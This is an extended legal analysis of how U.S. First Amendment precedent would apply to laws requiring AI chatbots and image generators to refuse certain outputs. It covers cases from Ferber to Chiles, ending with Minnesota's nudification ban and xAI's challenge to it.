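If a court treated a chatbot's reply as it would the same words from a person, most laws that make the chatbot refuse could survive in two main ways. The forbidden reply could fall into one of the old categories of unprotected speech, which the U.S. Supreme Court listed in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) as obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Otherwise, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Judges rarely add to the list. In 2010 the Court declined to create a category for videos of animal cruelty, and said that speech does not lose protection merely because its harms seem to outweigh its value.

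### Child sexual abuse imagery and obscenity

Photographs and videos of real children being abused have had no protection since *New York v. Ferber* (1982), whether or not they are obscene, because making them harms a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that rule to computer-generated images that show no real child. Congress had banned any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor. The government argued that such images encourage abusers and make it harder to prove which pictures are real. The Court answered that virtual images record no crime and the ban would also reach serious films, including versions of *Romeo and Juliet*.

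States and Congress can still forbid obscene images. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower statute on obscene images of minors, including drawings and computer images. A jury convicted a man of receiving anime images, and he argued that no real child appeared in them. The federal appeals court in St Louis rejected his argument in 2025 because obscene images lack protection whether the children are real or fictional (Hall Approved, *United States v. Eddie Seaton*).

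The first major appeal about AI images concerned Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man who used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of photorealistic images of children in sexual situations. According to Techlicious, investigators found them after Meta reported an image he had sent to a minor on Instagram. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the images at home. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) explains that the judges thought they were bound by two precedents, *Ashcroft* and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects possession of obscene material in one's home. The ruling did not address the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending one to a minor. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge wrote a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for new guidance in light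 of the technology.

*Anderegg* does little to protect an AI company, because *Stanley* protects a person's home, and a company that generates an obscene image on its servers and sends it to a customer is distributing it. A law that required models to refuse to generate obscene images of children would almost certainly survive. A law covering sexual images made from a real child's photograph would probably survive too. *Ashcroft* left that question open, and most appeals courts have since decided it against the defendant. A ban on every sexual image of an apparent minor would go further than *Ashcroft* allows. The Court in *Ashcroft* assumed that making virtual images harms nobody, but the state could now argue that this assumption fails for AI, because a model may have learned from photographs of real abuse. The law professor Daniel Lyons thinks the Court should reconsider *Ashcroft* because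 of AI (*AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, 2026).

*Ferber* does not apply to text, which is most of what chatbots produce. A state that required a model to refuse to write a sexual story would have to show that the story was obscene, and prosecutors seldom bring obscenity cases over text alone.

### Defamation

A false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation is unprotected only if the speaker was at fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A private person must usually prove at least carelessness. In May 2025, a Georgia court applied these rules to ChatGPT. A journalist had asked it to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost. The judge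 found that a reasonable reader who had seen the product's warnings would not have taken the reply as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even careless.

States can let people sue over defamatory outputs, although plaintiffs may struggle to win. States could not require models to withhold every false statement. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that falsity alone does not remove protection. An order that a model say nothing unfavourable about a named person would also fail because it would suppress true statements. An order against repeating a specific statement that a trial has found false would have a better chance of surviving, and a company could try to comply by using a filter.

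### Instructions for crimes and weapons

Courts distinguish urging a crime from explaining how to commit one. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects advocacy of violence unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot's essay in praise of sabotage would nearly always be protected under that test. Instructions raise a different problem, because a reader who already wants to commit the crime can follow them months later.

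The strongest precedent for holding someone liable for instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer in Maryland followed a manual called *Hit Man* to murder three people, and the victims' families sued its publisher. For the purposes of its defence, the publisher conceded that it had intended the book to help murderers. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because the book aided crime instead of merely advocating it. The publisher later settled. Its concession makes *Rice* hard to apply to a chatbot, since the judges suggested that the Constitution might well protect a publisher who merely foresaw that some reader would misuse a book.

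In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on "material support" for foreign terrorist organisations, even as applied to Americans who wanted to teach a Kurdish group to settle disputes peacefully through international law. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court described *Holder* as a case that called for strict scrutiny because the government was regulating speech by its content, although lawyers sometimes cite it as an exception for dangerous speech. The government still won *Holder*, partly because the speakers planned to work directly with the organisations and partly because the justices deferred to Congress and the president on national security. A state legislature that regulates chatbots for the general public could not count on either advantage.

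Whether a required refusal survives depends largely on which requests the law covers. A rule that a model must refuse a user who has announced a violent plan should survive, because it resembles a 1999 federal statute against teaching bomb-making to someone the teacher knows intends violence. A rule against detailed help with mass-casualty weapons, regardless of who asks, would probably face strict scrutiny but has a good chance of passing it, because the state's interest is very strong and few lawful users need the details. A ban on explaining how burglars defeat locks would probably fail, because locksmiths, novelists and worried homeowners want the same explanation and can find it in a library.

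### Sexual material and other harms to children

States have long had the power to keep children from seeing sexual material that adults may lawfully see. *Paxton* was about how much a state may inconvenience adults in order to do so. Texas requires a website to check its visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. By six votes to three, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Justice Thomas reasoned that the power to keep material from children includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age, so the burden on adults was only incidental. He said the earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny were different because those laws banned the material for adults too.

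The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that after *Paxton*, courts can apply different tests to burdens and bans on the same speech. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* objects to the Court's new idea of "partially protected speech". Still, *Paxton* gives fairly clear guidance on explicit material from chatbots. A state could make a chatbot refuse pornographic role-play with users it knows to be children, and could probably require an age check before the chatbot offers it to anyone. If the state made the chatbot refuse adults as well, the law would be a ban, and courts would apply strict scrutiny unless the material was obscene even for adults.

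Most of the other content that legislators want to keep chatbots from giving children is not sexual, and the leading case on such content is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that a state cannot create a category of speech that is unprotected only for children, and he noted that children's books such as *Grimms' Fairy Tales* are already gory. He also required proof that the games caused harm, but California's studies showed at most a weak correlation.

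Adam's Law targets flattery and claims of consciousness by AI companions. Neither is obscene, so a court that followed *Brown* would ask California for evidence that they cause harm. The state could reply that a companion adapting to one lonely child for months is very different from a boxed video game. The *Brown* majority gave little weight to a similar argument about interactive games. But Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, thought new technology called for more caution, and both are still on the Court.

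Some judges are already applying *Paxton* to nonsexual material. In late 2025, a federal appeals court allowed Florida, while litigation continued, to enforce a law that keeps younger children off some social media. The majority wrote that age checks do not automatically trigger strict scrutiny because they do not amount to a "ban on speech to adults". *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the court for dropping the sexual-content condition that had made *Paxton* look limited. If other courts follow, states will find it easier to defend age checks for chatbots, but the reasoning does not support a rule about a chatbot's outputs once the user's age is known.

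### Encouragement of self-harm

A law against encouraging suicide fits none of the old categories neatly. *Brandenburg* allows punishment for inciting *lawless* action, and suicide is generally not a crime. The closest precedent is a Minnesota case against William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's highest court held that Minnesota could not punish him for "encouraging" or "advising" suicide, because a ban on either covered too much protected speech. The state could punish him for "assisting" suicide, even by words alone, if he gave a particular person what that person needed to do it. Massachusetts judges went further in 2019, when they treated Michelle Carter's words as part of the crime and upheld her manslaughter conviction. She had told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck that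 was filling with carbon monoxide.

Lyons expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to rules against self-harm messages and strike them down. He is probably right about any rule as broad as the GUARD Act's original wording, which also covered encouraging adults to harm themselves. The current version is more likely to survive, because soliciting, inducing or coercing a minor means putting pressure on a particular person, as in Carter's case. The state's interest in keeping children alive is compelling, and prosecutors could offer conversation logs, which are better evidence of causation than California had in *Brown*.

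Unlike a required refusal, the crisis referral in California's SB 243 makes a company say something. Courts review such orders leniently when they require plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and a crisis line's phone number easily fits that description. A company might argue that the lenient test does not apply because a conversation with a grieving user is not an advertisement.

### Professional advice

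States have long decided who may practise medicine or law, but they have less power over what licensed people say to their clients than many officials had assumed. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate, less protected category. The case arose because California had tried to make pregnancy centres that oppose abortion post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

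*Chiles* concerned Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. Colorado forbids counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allows them to support a minor who is exploring an identity or undergoing a gender transition. The lower courts had treated the law as regulating medical treatment and affecting speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote that calling talk a "therapeutic modality" does not turn it into conduct, and that Colorado had allowed one viewpoint and banned the other. He added that the same deference to professional opinion would once have let a state forbid counsellors to affirm gay patients, since psychiatrists used to classify homosexuality as a disorder.

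The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny instead of striking the law down itself. SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail as applied to talk therapy. Justice Jackson warned in a dissent, quoted by CAFE, that treatment by speech might become "effectively unregulatable".

Justice Kagan's concurrence matters more for chatbots than the outcome does. She and Justice Sotomayor agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, but they thought a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would be a harder case. They thought this was especially true in health care, where rules about treatment inevitably mention what practitioners say. The provision of Adam's Law on diagnosing or treating a child's condition looks like such a law, because it applies whatever the diagnosis. With Justice Jackson's vote, Kagan's approach would have three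 supporters. The other six justices joined an opinion that generally applies strict scrutiny to any regulation of content, so California will probably have to meet that standard.

California could also appeal to its power to license professionals. Gorsuch accepted that states have traditionally set professional qualifications, and a chatbot has none. But Colorado conceded in *Chiles* that unlicensed "life coaches" could lawfully give the advice it forbade counsellors to give. If a state lets an unlicensed neighbour say what a rash looks like, it will have trouble justifying a law that stops a chatbot from doing the same. A ban on *claiming* to hold a licence, like the GUARD Act's, is much safer because it resembles old laws against fraud and impersonation.

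Malpractice suits may survive *Chiles* too. Gorsuch distinguished them from Colorado's law because the patient must prove that the practitioner's breach of duty caused an injury, so speech that harms nobody creates no liability. By the same reasoning, a state could more easily defend awarding damages to a patient injured by a chatbot's advice than fining every diagnosis a chatbot gives.

### Whose state of mind counts?

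Several of the exceptions depend on what the speaker was thinking. *Brandenburg* requires intent to incite. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who had sent hundreds of frightening messages to a singer, the Court held that a state cannot punish a threat unless the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that it would seem threatening. These rules give some protection to people who speak clumsily or in anger. If a chatbot tells a user "I know where you live", the law does not recognise a mind in the model that could have meant the words or ignored a risk. On a literal reading of *Counterman*, the threat would be protected however much it frightened the user. To avoid that result, a court would have to look for a culpable state of mind elsewhere or drop the requirement.

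If a law requires knowledge, the obvious party to examine is the company that runs the model. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not convict a bookseller for stocking an obscene book unless he knew something of its contents. An AI company knows that its model will produce some forbidden replies, but usually not which ones. Its position resembles Twitter's in a 2023 case, in which the Court held that the company's general awareness of terrorists among its users did not make it an accomplice to an attack. The Court was interpreting a statute rather than the Constitution, but it was wary of general knowledge for similar reasons. A company has much more specific knowledge if its tests show that one kind of prompt reliably produces a forbidden reply. If it releases the model anyway, the GUARD Act's standard of knowledge or "reckless disregard" could apply.

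Courts can instead look to the user. Someone who has a model write a threat and sends it to his former wife has made a threat, and a court need not decide whether the model intended anything. This approach fails when the user is the victim, as in the suicide cases, or is an innocent reader of a false statement about somebody else. Legislators could still use it to draft narrower duties, requiring a refusal only when the conversation reveals an unlawful purpose. Such a law would let the network administrator get the exploit and deny it to a thief who revealed his plans, but a thief who kept quiet about them would still get it.

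Plaintiffs often prefer to treat a harmful output as a product defect, because a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous design regardless of what it knew or intended. Garcia's lawyers did this, with partial success before Judge Conway. Lyons argues that calling the output a defect should make no difference, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that people who picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs did not have to pay damages for emotional distress. The law they were accused of breaking did not mention the content of speech, but the jury had to judge what the signs said in order to apply it.

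Lyons's objection holds for only some defects. A jury could find that an app should have checked ages, or should not have sent a child notifications at three in the morning, without reading any replies. But it would have to decide that a particular sentence was bad before finding a filter defective for letting it through. If product law avoided the constitutional rules on fault in such cases, a senator could avoid the *Sullivan* rule by suing a newspaper over its defective editorial process. A test based on what the company knew fits the precedents better in these cases, although it leaves some people without a remedy when a model causes harm that nobody at the company foresaw.

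### The election-deepfake rulings

Federal judges have ruled on several state laws about deceptive AI-generated media in elections. These laws regulated the people who posted the material and the platforms that carried it. None required a model to refuse, so the rulings apply to models only by analogy. They are still the best evidence of how courts treat AI-made political content when a human speaker is clearly involved.

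California passed two such laws in September 2024. AB 2839 let almost anyone who received a "materially deceptive" image, video or recording sue whoever posted it if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, challenged the law, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee joined him. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them on 29 August 2025.

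Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it banned deepfakes that hurt a candidate but allowed ones that flattered a candidate. California compared the law to those on defamation and fraud, but he answered that it required no actual injury and let uninjured people sue. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections and that deepfakes threaten it. The law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, public education or a narrower statute, would be inadequate. Parody was lawful with a label, but the label had to be so large that it could fill the screen, and Mendez thought it would "kill the joke". He also found the law vague. His injunction protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement.

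The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down as applied to X and the video site Rumble, but on a different ground. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that generally prevents states from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post. In a separate judgment on 20 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California expressly left the platforms' First Amendment claims undecided. News reports often merge the two rulings, but the difference matters for AI companies because Section 230 protects a service from liability for content that somebody else provides, and a chatbot company helps to create what its model writes. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the statute might not cover such text.

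Hawaii's Act 191 carried criminal penalties, including jail, for distributing deceptive AI media without a disclaimer between February and November of an election year. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident who shared its posts challenged the law, and on 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she applied strict scrutiny and found that Hawaii had not shown why teaching voters to recognise fakes would work less well than the law. She also worried that the law let enforcement depend on officials' judgements about what might hurt a candidate.

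The Montana case shows how mild the altered material can be. A political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates to which it had added pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained under the state's deepfake law, which required a disclaimer on such material. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, federal judge Susan Watters ruled on 16 September 2026 that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. She granted only a preliminary injunction, which protects the committee and its treasurer while the case continues. Montana could still enforce the law against others and could still win the case.

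A law that made image generators refuse realistic pictures that *harm* a candidate would have the viewpoint problem that Mendez and Watters identified. It would also burden users more than these laws did, because Kohls could have posted his video with a label, while a user whose model refuses has nothing to post. The state might reply that a satirist can still edit a video by hand, and that courts should apply a less demanding test to rules about tools, as Salib argues. That reply is weak if the rule targets one side of political debate, but stronger if it covers every realistic image of a candidate, flattering or not. Even then, the state would have to explain why a label would not be enough. Mendez pointed to demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote as a safer target. A law that required chatbots to take care not to give voters the wrong polling date would have a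 good chance of surviving in court.

### Catastrophic-risk laws and licences

California's SB 1047 was the best-known attempt to regulate AI for catastrophic risk, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, before any court could consider it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain hazardous capabilities, such as enabling mass-casualty weapons, or take precautions against misuse. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argued that the bill was constitutional, though its writers disagreed about the bill's merits.

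The paper mainly argues that AI outputs are generally not human expression, which doesn't help if a court has decided to treat them as if they were. One of its two other arguments is that courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to rules about what an expressive thing *does*. The paper compares SB 1047 to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which may stop protesters from burning effigies without violating their rights. Gorsuch used nearly the same example in *Chiles* to illustrate laws that escape strict scrutiny, but it fits written instructions badly. A fire is dangerous whatever the protesters mean by it, whereas instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous because a reader understands them. The comparison works better for a model that itself breaks into a network or operates laboratory equipment, since it can do damage without communicating anything to anyone.

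The Lawfare article also argues that the Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on very dangerous speech, including speech integral to crime and help for terrorists. The later decision in *Chiles* weakens this argument but does not defeat it. The Court confined the crime exception to speech closely connected to a separate unlawful act, and it described *Holder* as a case for strict scrutiny. But the government won *Holder*, and a law limited to blocking help with mass killing could survive too. Challengers would propose less restrictive measures, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, and the state would have to show why these were not enough. The article accepts that some safety laws would fail even its more lenient test, including one that set standards too high for any model to pass.

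A licensing law would stop a model's release until an official approved it. Opponents call this a prior restraint, an order that prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other regulation, partly because many of the founding generation understood press freedom to forbid the English system of licensing printers. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that licensing could still survive. They call it an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts permit if the procedure protects applicants. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development.

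The usual model for such a procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It requires the censor to decide quickly and, to block a film, to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. AI licensing would struggle to produce quick decisions, because thorough safety testing may take months. Mark and Scher themselves worry that agencies move too slowly for AI. A government could avoid *Freedman* if its licence had nothing to do with content, like a permit for a rally in a park. Testing whether a model can break into a dummy network comes close to that, unlike testing whether it will *explain* how to break in.

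Refusing to license a model would also block all its harmless outputs. Challengers would cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not shut down a scandal sheet for what it had already printed. The state could answer that a developer, unlike the newspaper's editor, can fix the fault and apply again.

The challengers' closest software precedent is weaker than its fame suggests. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in the 1990s because he needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. A federal judge held that its source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher read the case as protecting code that researchers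 use to explain ideas to one another. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

They are less confident about a proposal to classify AI research the way the United States classifies nuclear secrets. They consider this a "classic" prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979, a judge found such a threat and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right. An order against publishing a model's weights would likewise become useless once somebody put a copy online.

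## When is a rule about AI outputs too broad or too vague?

Courts can strike down a law with a lawful purpose if it is overbroad, meaning it covers too much, or vague, meaning people can't tell what it covers. Suppose a state wants to stop chatbots from urging people to kill themselves. A ban on mentioning suicide would be clear to any company but overbroad, because it would also cover a plot summary of *Anna Karenina* and an answer to a widow who asks what to tell her children about her husband's suicide. A ban on writing anything "unhealthy" would be vague. The legislators may have had only a few terrible replies in mind, but a company could not tell which ones, and an official could apply the word to a dessert recipe.

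Legislators can often fix a vague or overbroad law by redrafting it, though fixing one problem may create the other. For example, if they clarify a ban on "unhealthy" outputs by defining "unhealthy" as any mention of suicide, the law becomes clear but overbroad.

Overbreadth and vagueness also differ in who can raise them. People can normally challenge a law only for what it does to them. Overbreadth is an exception, because people whose lawful speech is threatened may stay silent instead of suing. A challenger can therefore rely on the law's effect on others, but must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. This exception mostly doesn't apply to vagueness. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court held that someone whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is unclear for other people. The maker of an app that only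 turns photographs of strangers into fake nudes could therefore try an overbreadth claim against a ban on such apps, but a vagueness claim would be very unlikely to succeed.

### What Minnesota's nudification ban covers

Minnesota's HF 1606 (*Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*) prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" images or videos with it, or nudifying them on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising a service that does this.

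Under Minnesota's nudification law, to "nudify" is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that did not appear in an original image of an identifiable person. The image must also be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the intimate part is that person's own. Legislators took the definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of any human being. That list makes sense in a law about where one person may touch another, but as a definition of nudity it is so broad that it would count most people on a beach as nude.

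The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator. Conventional photo-editing software should qualify. The exemption depends on what the service requires, so an artist who spends an hour refining her prompts does not make a service exempt if a beginner could get the same picture with a one-sentence prompt. Mixed tools are harder to classify. In some photo editors, the user traces an area by hand, types three words and lets an AI model fill in the rest, and it is unclear from the law's text whether that takes substantial skill.

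Under HF 1606, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The statute counts each use of the service to nudify an image. Gizmodo misread it as imposing a fine each time somebody views a fake. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. The statute imposes no penalty on the user who asked for the picture, though other laws may.

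### Comparison with the revenge-porn statute

Minnesota already had a law against spreading private sexual images, which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's login details to get into her online storage and found a video of her having sex with another man. She warned him that sharing it was a crime, but he sent it to 44 people and posted it online. The Minnesota Court of Appeals threw out his conviction, holding that the statute was overbroad because it required no intent to harm and relied partly on a negligence standard. The state supreme court reversed that decision.

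The justices rejected the state's argument that the statute covered only unprotected speech. They gave the example of a man who, against his wife's wishes, shares a photograph of her breastfeeding. The statute may cover this although the picture is not obscene. They also declined to create a new unprotected category for invasions of privacy. They assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the statute passed, which few laws do, because its drafters had limited it in several ways. HF 1606 lacks most of those limits.

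| Element | Revenge-porn statute | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who spreads the image | The owner of the service, or anyone who advertises it |
| Consent | An offence only if the person depicted did not consent and the sender knew or should have known | Makes no difference |
| Intent | Intentional dissemination | No stated requirement |
| Dissemination | Required | Not required |
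| Privacy | The person depicted must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy | No requirement |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medical care, commercial images, matters of public interest, and research or education | One, for services that require a user's technical skill |
| Sanction | Criminal conviction | Civil penalties and private lawsuits |

The last row does not help Minnesota much, because the justices in *Casillas* wrote that a state may not do through civil law what the First Amendment forbids it to do through criminal law. They also quoted a Vermont court's warning that the prospect of steep damages can chill speech more than prosecution does.

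The most serious difference is that Minnesota's law has no consent element. In a post quoted in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson imagined uploading a picture of herself in a sundress and asking xAI's model Grok to put her in a bikini. On her reading, Grok would break the law by complying, even though she was the only person in the picture and had made the request herself. But a consent element is harder to apply to a model than to a person. The justices thought that anyone who wants to share a private image can "simply ask permission". A man who knows the woman in the photograph can do that, but an image generator has had no contact with her. If the law excused the generator whenever a user claimed to have consent, abusers would claim it. Minnesota's legislators could have excused services that took reasonable steps to check, for example by comparing the photograph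 with the user's own face, but they did not try.

The lack of an intent requirement matters because no company can reduce forbidden outputs to zero. As written, HF 1606 would penalise a careful company whose filter failed once as well as an app that advertised its ability to undress people in images. A court could soften this by reading "allow" to mean knowing or careless permission, since a company does not ordinarily allow what it tries to prevent. That reading would not soften the separate ban on nudifying an image "on behalf of a user", which contains neither "allow" nor a similar word.

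### Minnesota's reasons

In February 2026, three women told a House committee that a man they all knew and trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Megan Hurley, who had never taken a nude photograph of herself, missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the other women. The bill later passed with one vote against it.

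The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that xAI cannot bring a free-speech claim. The state's lawyers describe Grok Imagine, the company's image generator, as a tool that expresses nothing until a user gives it a prompt. They add that xAI cannot speak for its users, because its own rules forbid nudification and it has sued some of the people who attempted it. This last point is weaker than it looks, because xAI's users include people who want a shirtless caricature or a picture of themselves in swimwear, and the company's interests need not conflict with theirs.

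Minnesota argues that if the First Amendment applies, courts should use intermediate scrutiny. It compares nudification to the program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The comparison is imperfect because a judge has to look at what the resulting picture shows to tell whether a service has nudified a photograph. The state replies that courts sometimes have to examine speech to apply a neutral rule, and that its law targets a harm regardless of which ideas a picture conveys.

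The state's best argument is that laws against spreading fake nudes, including the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, generally help only after someone has found the image. More than half of victims do not know who made the fake images of them, according to testimony that the state cites, and the police struggle to reach some of the places where images are kept. The state says that relying on these laws deals with the damage without stopping its source. It also argues that the injury begins when the model makes the image and shows it to the user.

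Much of the harm described in *Casillas*, such as lost jobs and search results full of nude photographs, comes from other people seeing the image. But Guistolise does not know where her images are, and a law that applied only after they had spread would have come too late for her.

The state's lawyers make two arguments about satire that are hard to reconcile. They say that the law exempts parody because no reasonable person would take it for fact. But they also say that someone who wants to show a politician as a shirtless strongman may still make the picture without an automatic tool, a point they would not need to make if the law exempted the picture. The statute's test is whether a viewer would believe that the *body part* belongs to the politician, and a viewer could believe that while knowing that the scene never happened. The lawyers also accept that the law covers a fully clothed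 person whom an AI model depicts in a Speedo.

### xAI's reasons

xAI does not dispute that Minnesota has a compelling interest. In its complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), the company concedes that the state may try to stop people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent, but argues that HF 1606 also punishes it for helping to create a great deal of protected speech. Its exhibits include scantily clad pictures of President Trump and of its own owner, Elon Musk. Gizmodo describes another, which shows Governor J.D. Pritzker of Illinois and the former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The company adds medical and religious illustrations, pictures made with consent and pictures that nobody shares. It also objects that the law has no safe harbour for services that police misuse. According to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’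 ban*, the federal Justice Department backed the company's suit.

xAI's overbreadth claim is incomplete because the test compares a law's unlawful applications with its lawful ones, and xAI has given figures for only one of these. It reported suspending 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sending 73,604 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, but gave no figure for satirical or consensual images. The state's evidence is also incomplete. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites an estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which 23,000 appeared to depict children. Those 23,000 are the easiest to ban, but they are less than 1% of the total. Whether the state could lawfully forbid the rest depends largely on how many of the adults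 had consented, which the estimate does not show.

The state also overstates what *Casillas* decided. The justices held only that a carefully limited law could restrict revenge porn. They rejected the argument that revenge porn is constitutionally unprotected, yet the state's lawyers cite the decision to support that argument.

xAI would do better to rely on strict scrutiny, if it can persuade a court to apply it. Imagine that 900 of every 1,000 images covered by the law show people who never agreed to them, and the other 100 are consensual or satirical. A judge might well find that 100 is not substantial compared with 900 and reject the overbreadth claim. Under strict scrutiny, the judge would ask whether a narrower law could have stopped the 900 as effectively while sparing the 100. Minnesota would then have to explain why it covered swimwear, why it made no allowance for consent and why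 it did not protect companies that take reasonable precautions. It has a plausible answer on consent, but not much of one on swimwear.

### The litigation so far

Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and two days later asked for an emergency order to stop the law from taking effect on 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, writing that xAI's wait of nearly three months suggested the harm was not immediate (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

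Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly for the same reason. He also found that the balance of harms favoured the state, but he left the First Amendment question open. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he called the constitutional issues complex and wrote that they "deserve, and will receive, full consideration" in his later ruling on the state's motion to dismiss the case. xAI appealed the same day. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal.

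The law had consequences before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota for fear of fines. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* suggests that the product did change. If a company switches off a whole editing feature, users lose its lawful uses as well as its unlawful ones.

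On 2 October the Eighth Circuit appeals court granted the injunction that Frank had refused. It did not explain its order, so it is unclear which of his findings the judges doubted, though they may have disagreed with him about delay. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, in a decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). A state legislator in that case had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have viewed the three-month delay in the case before Frank differently.

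The October order may also have a narrow reach. xAI had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant. Such an order would not obviously protect other companies, or stop a woman whose picture Grok had altered from suing xAI herself. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no later ruling in the appeal or on the motion to dismiss. HF 1606 therefore remains law, but its constitutionality is undecided and Minnesota cannot for now enforce it against xAI.

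### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

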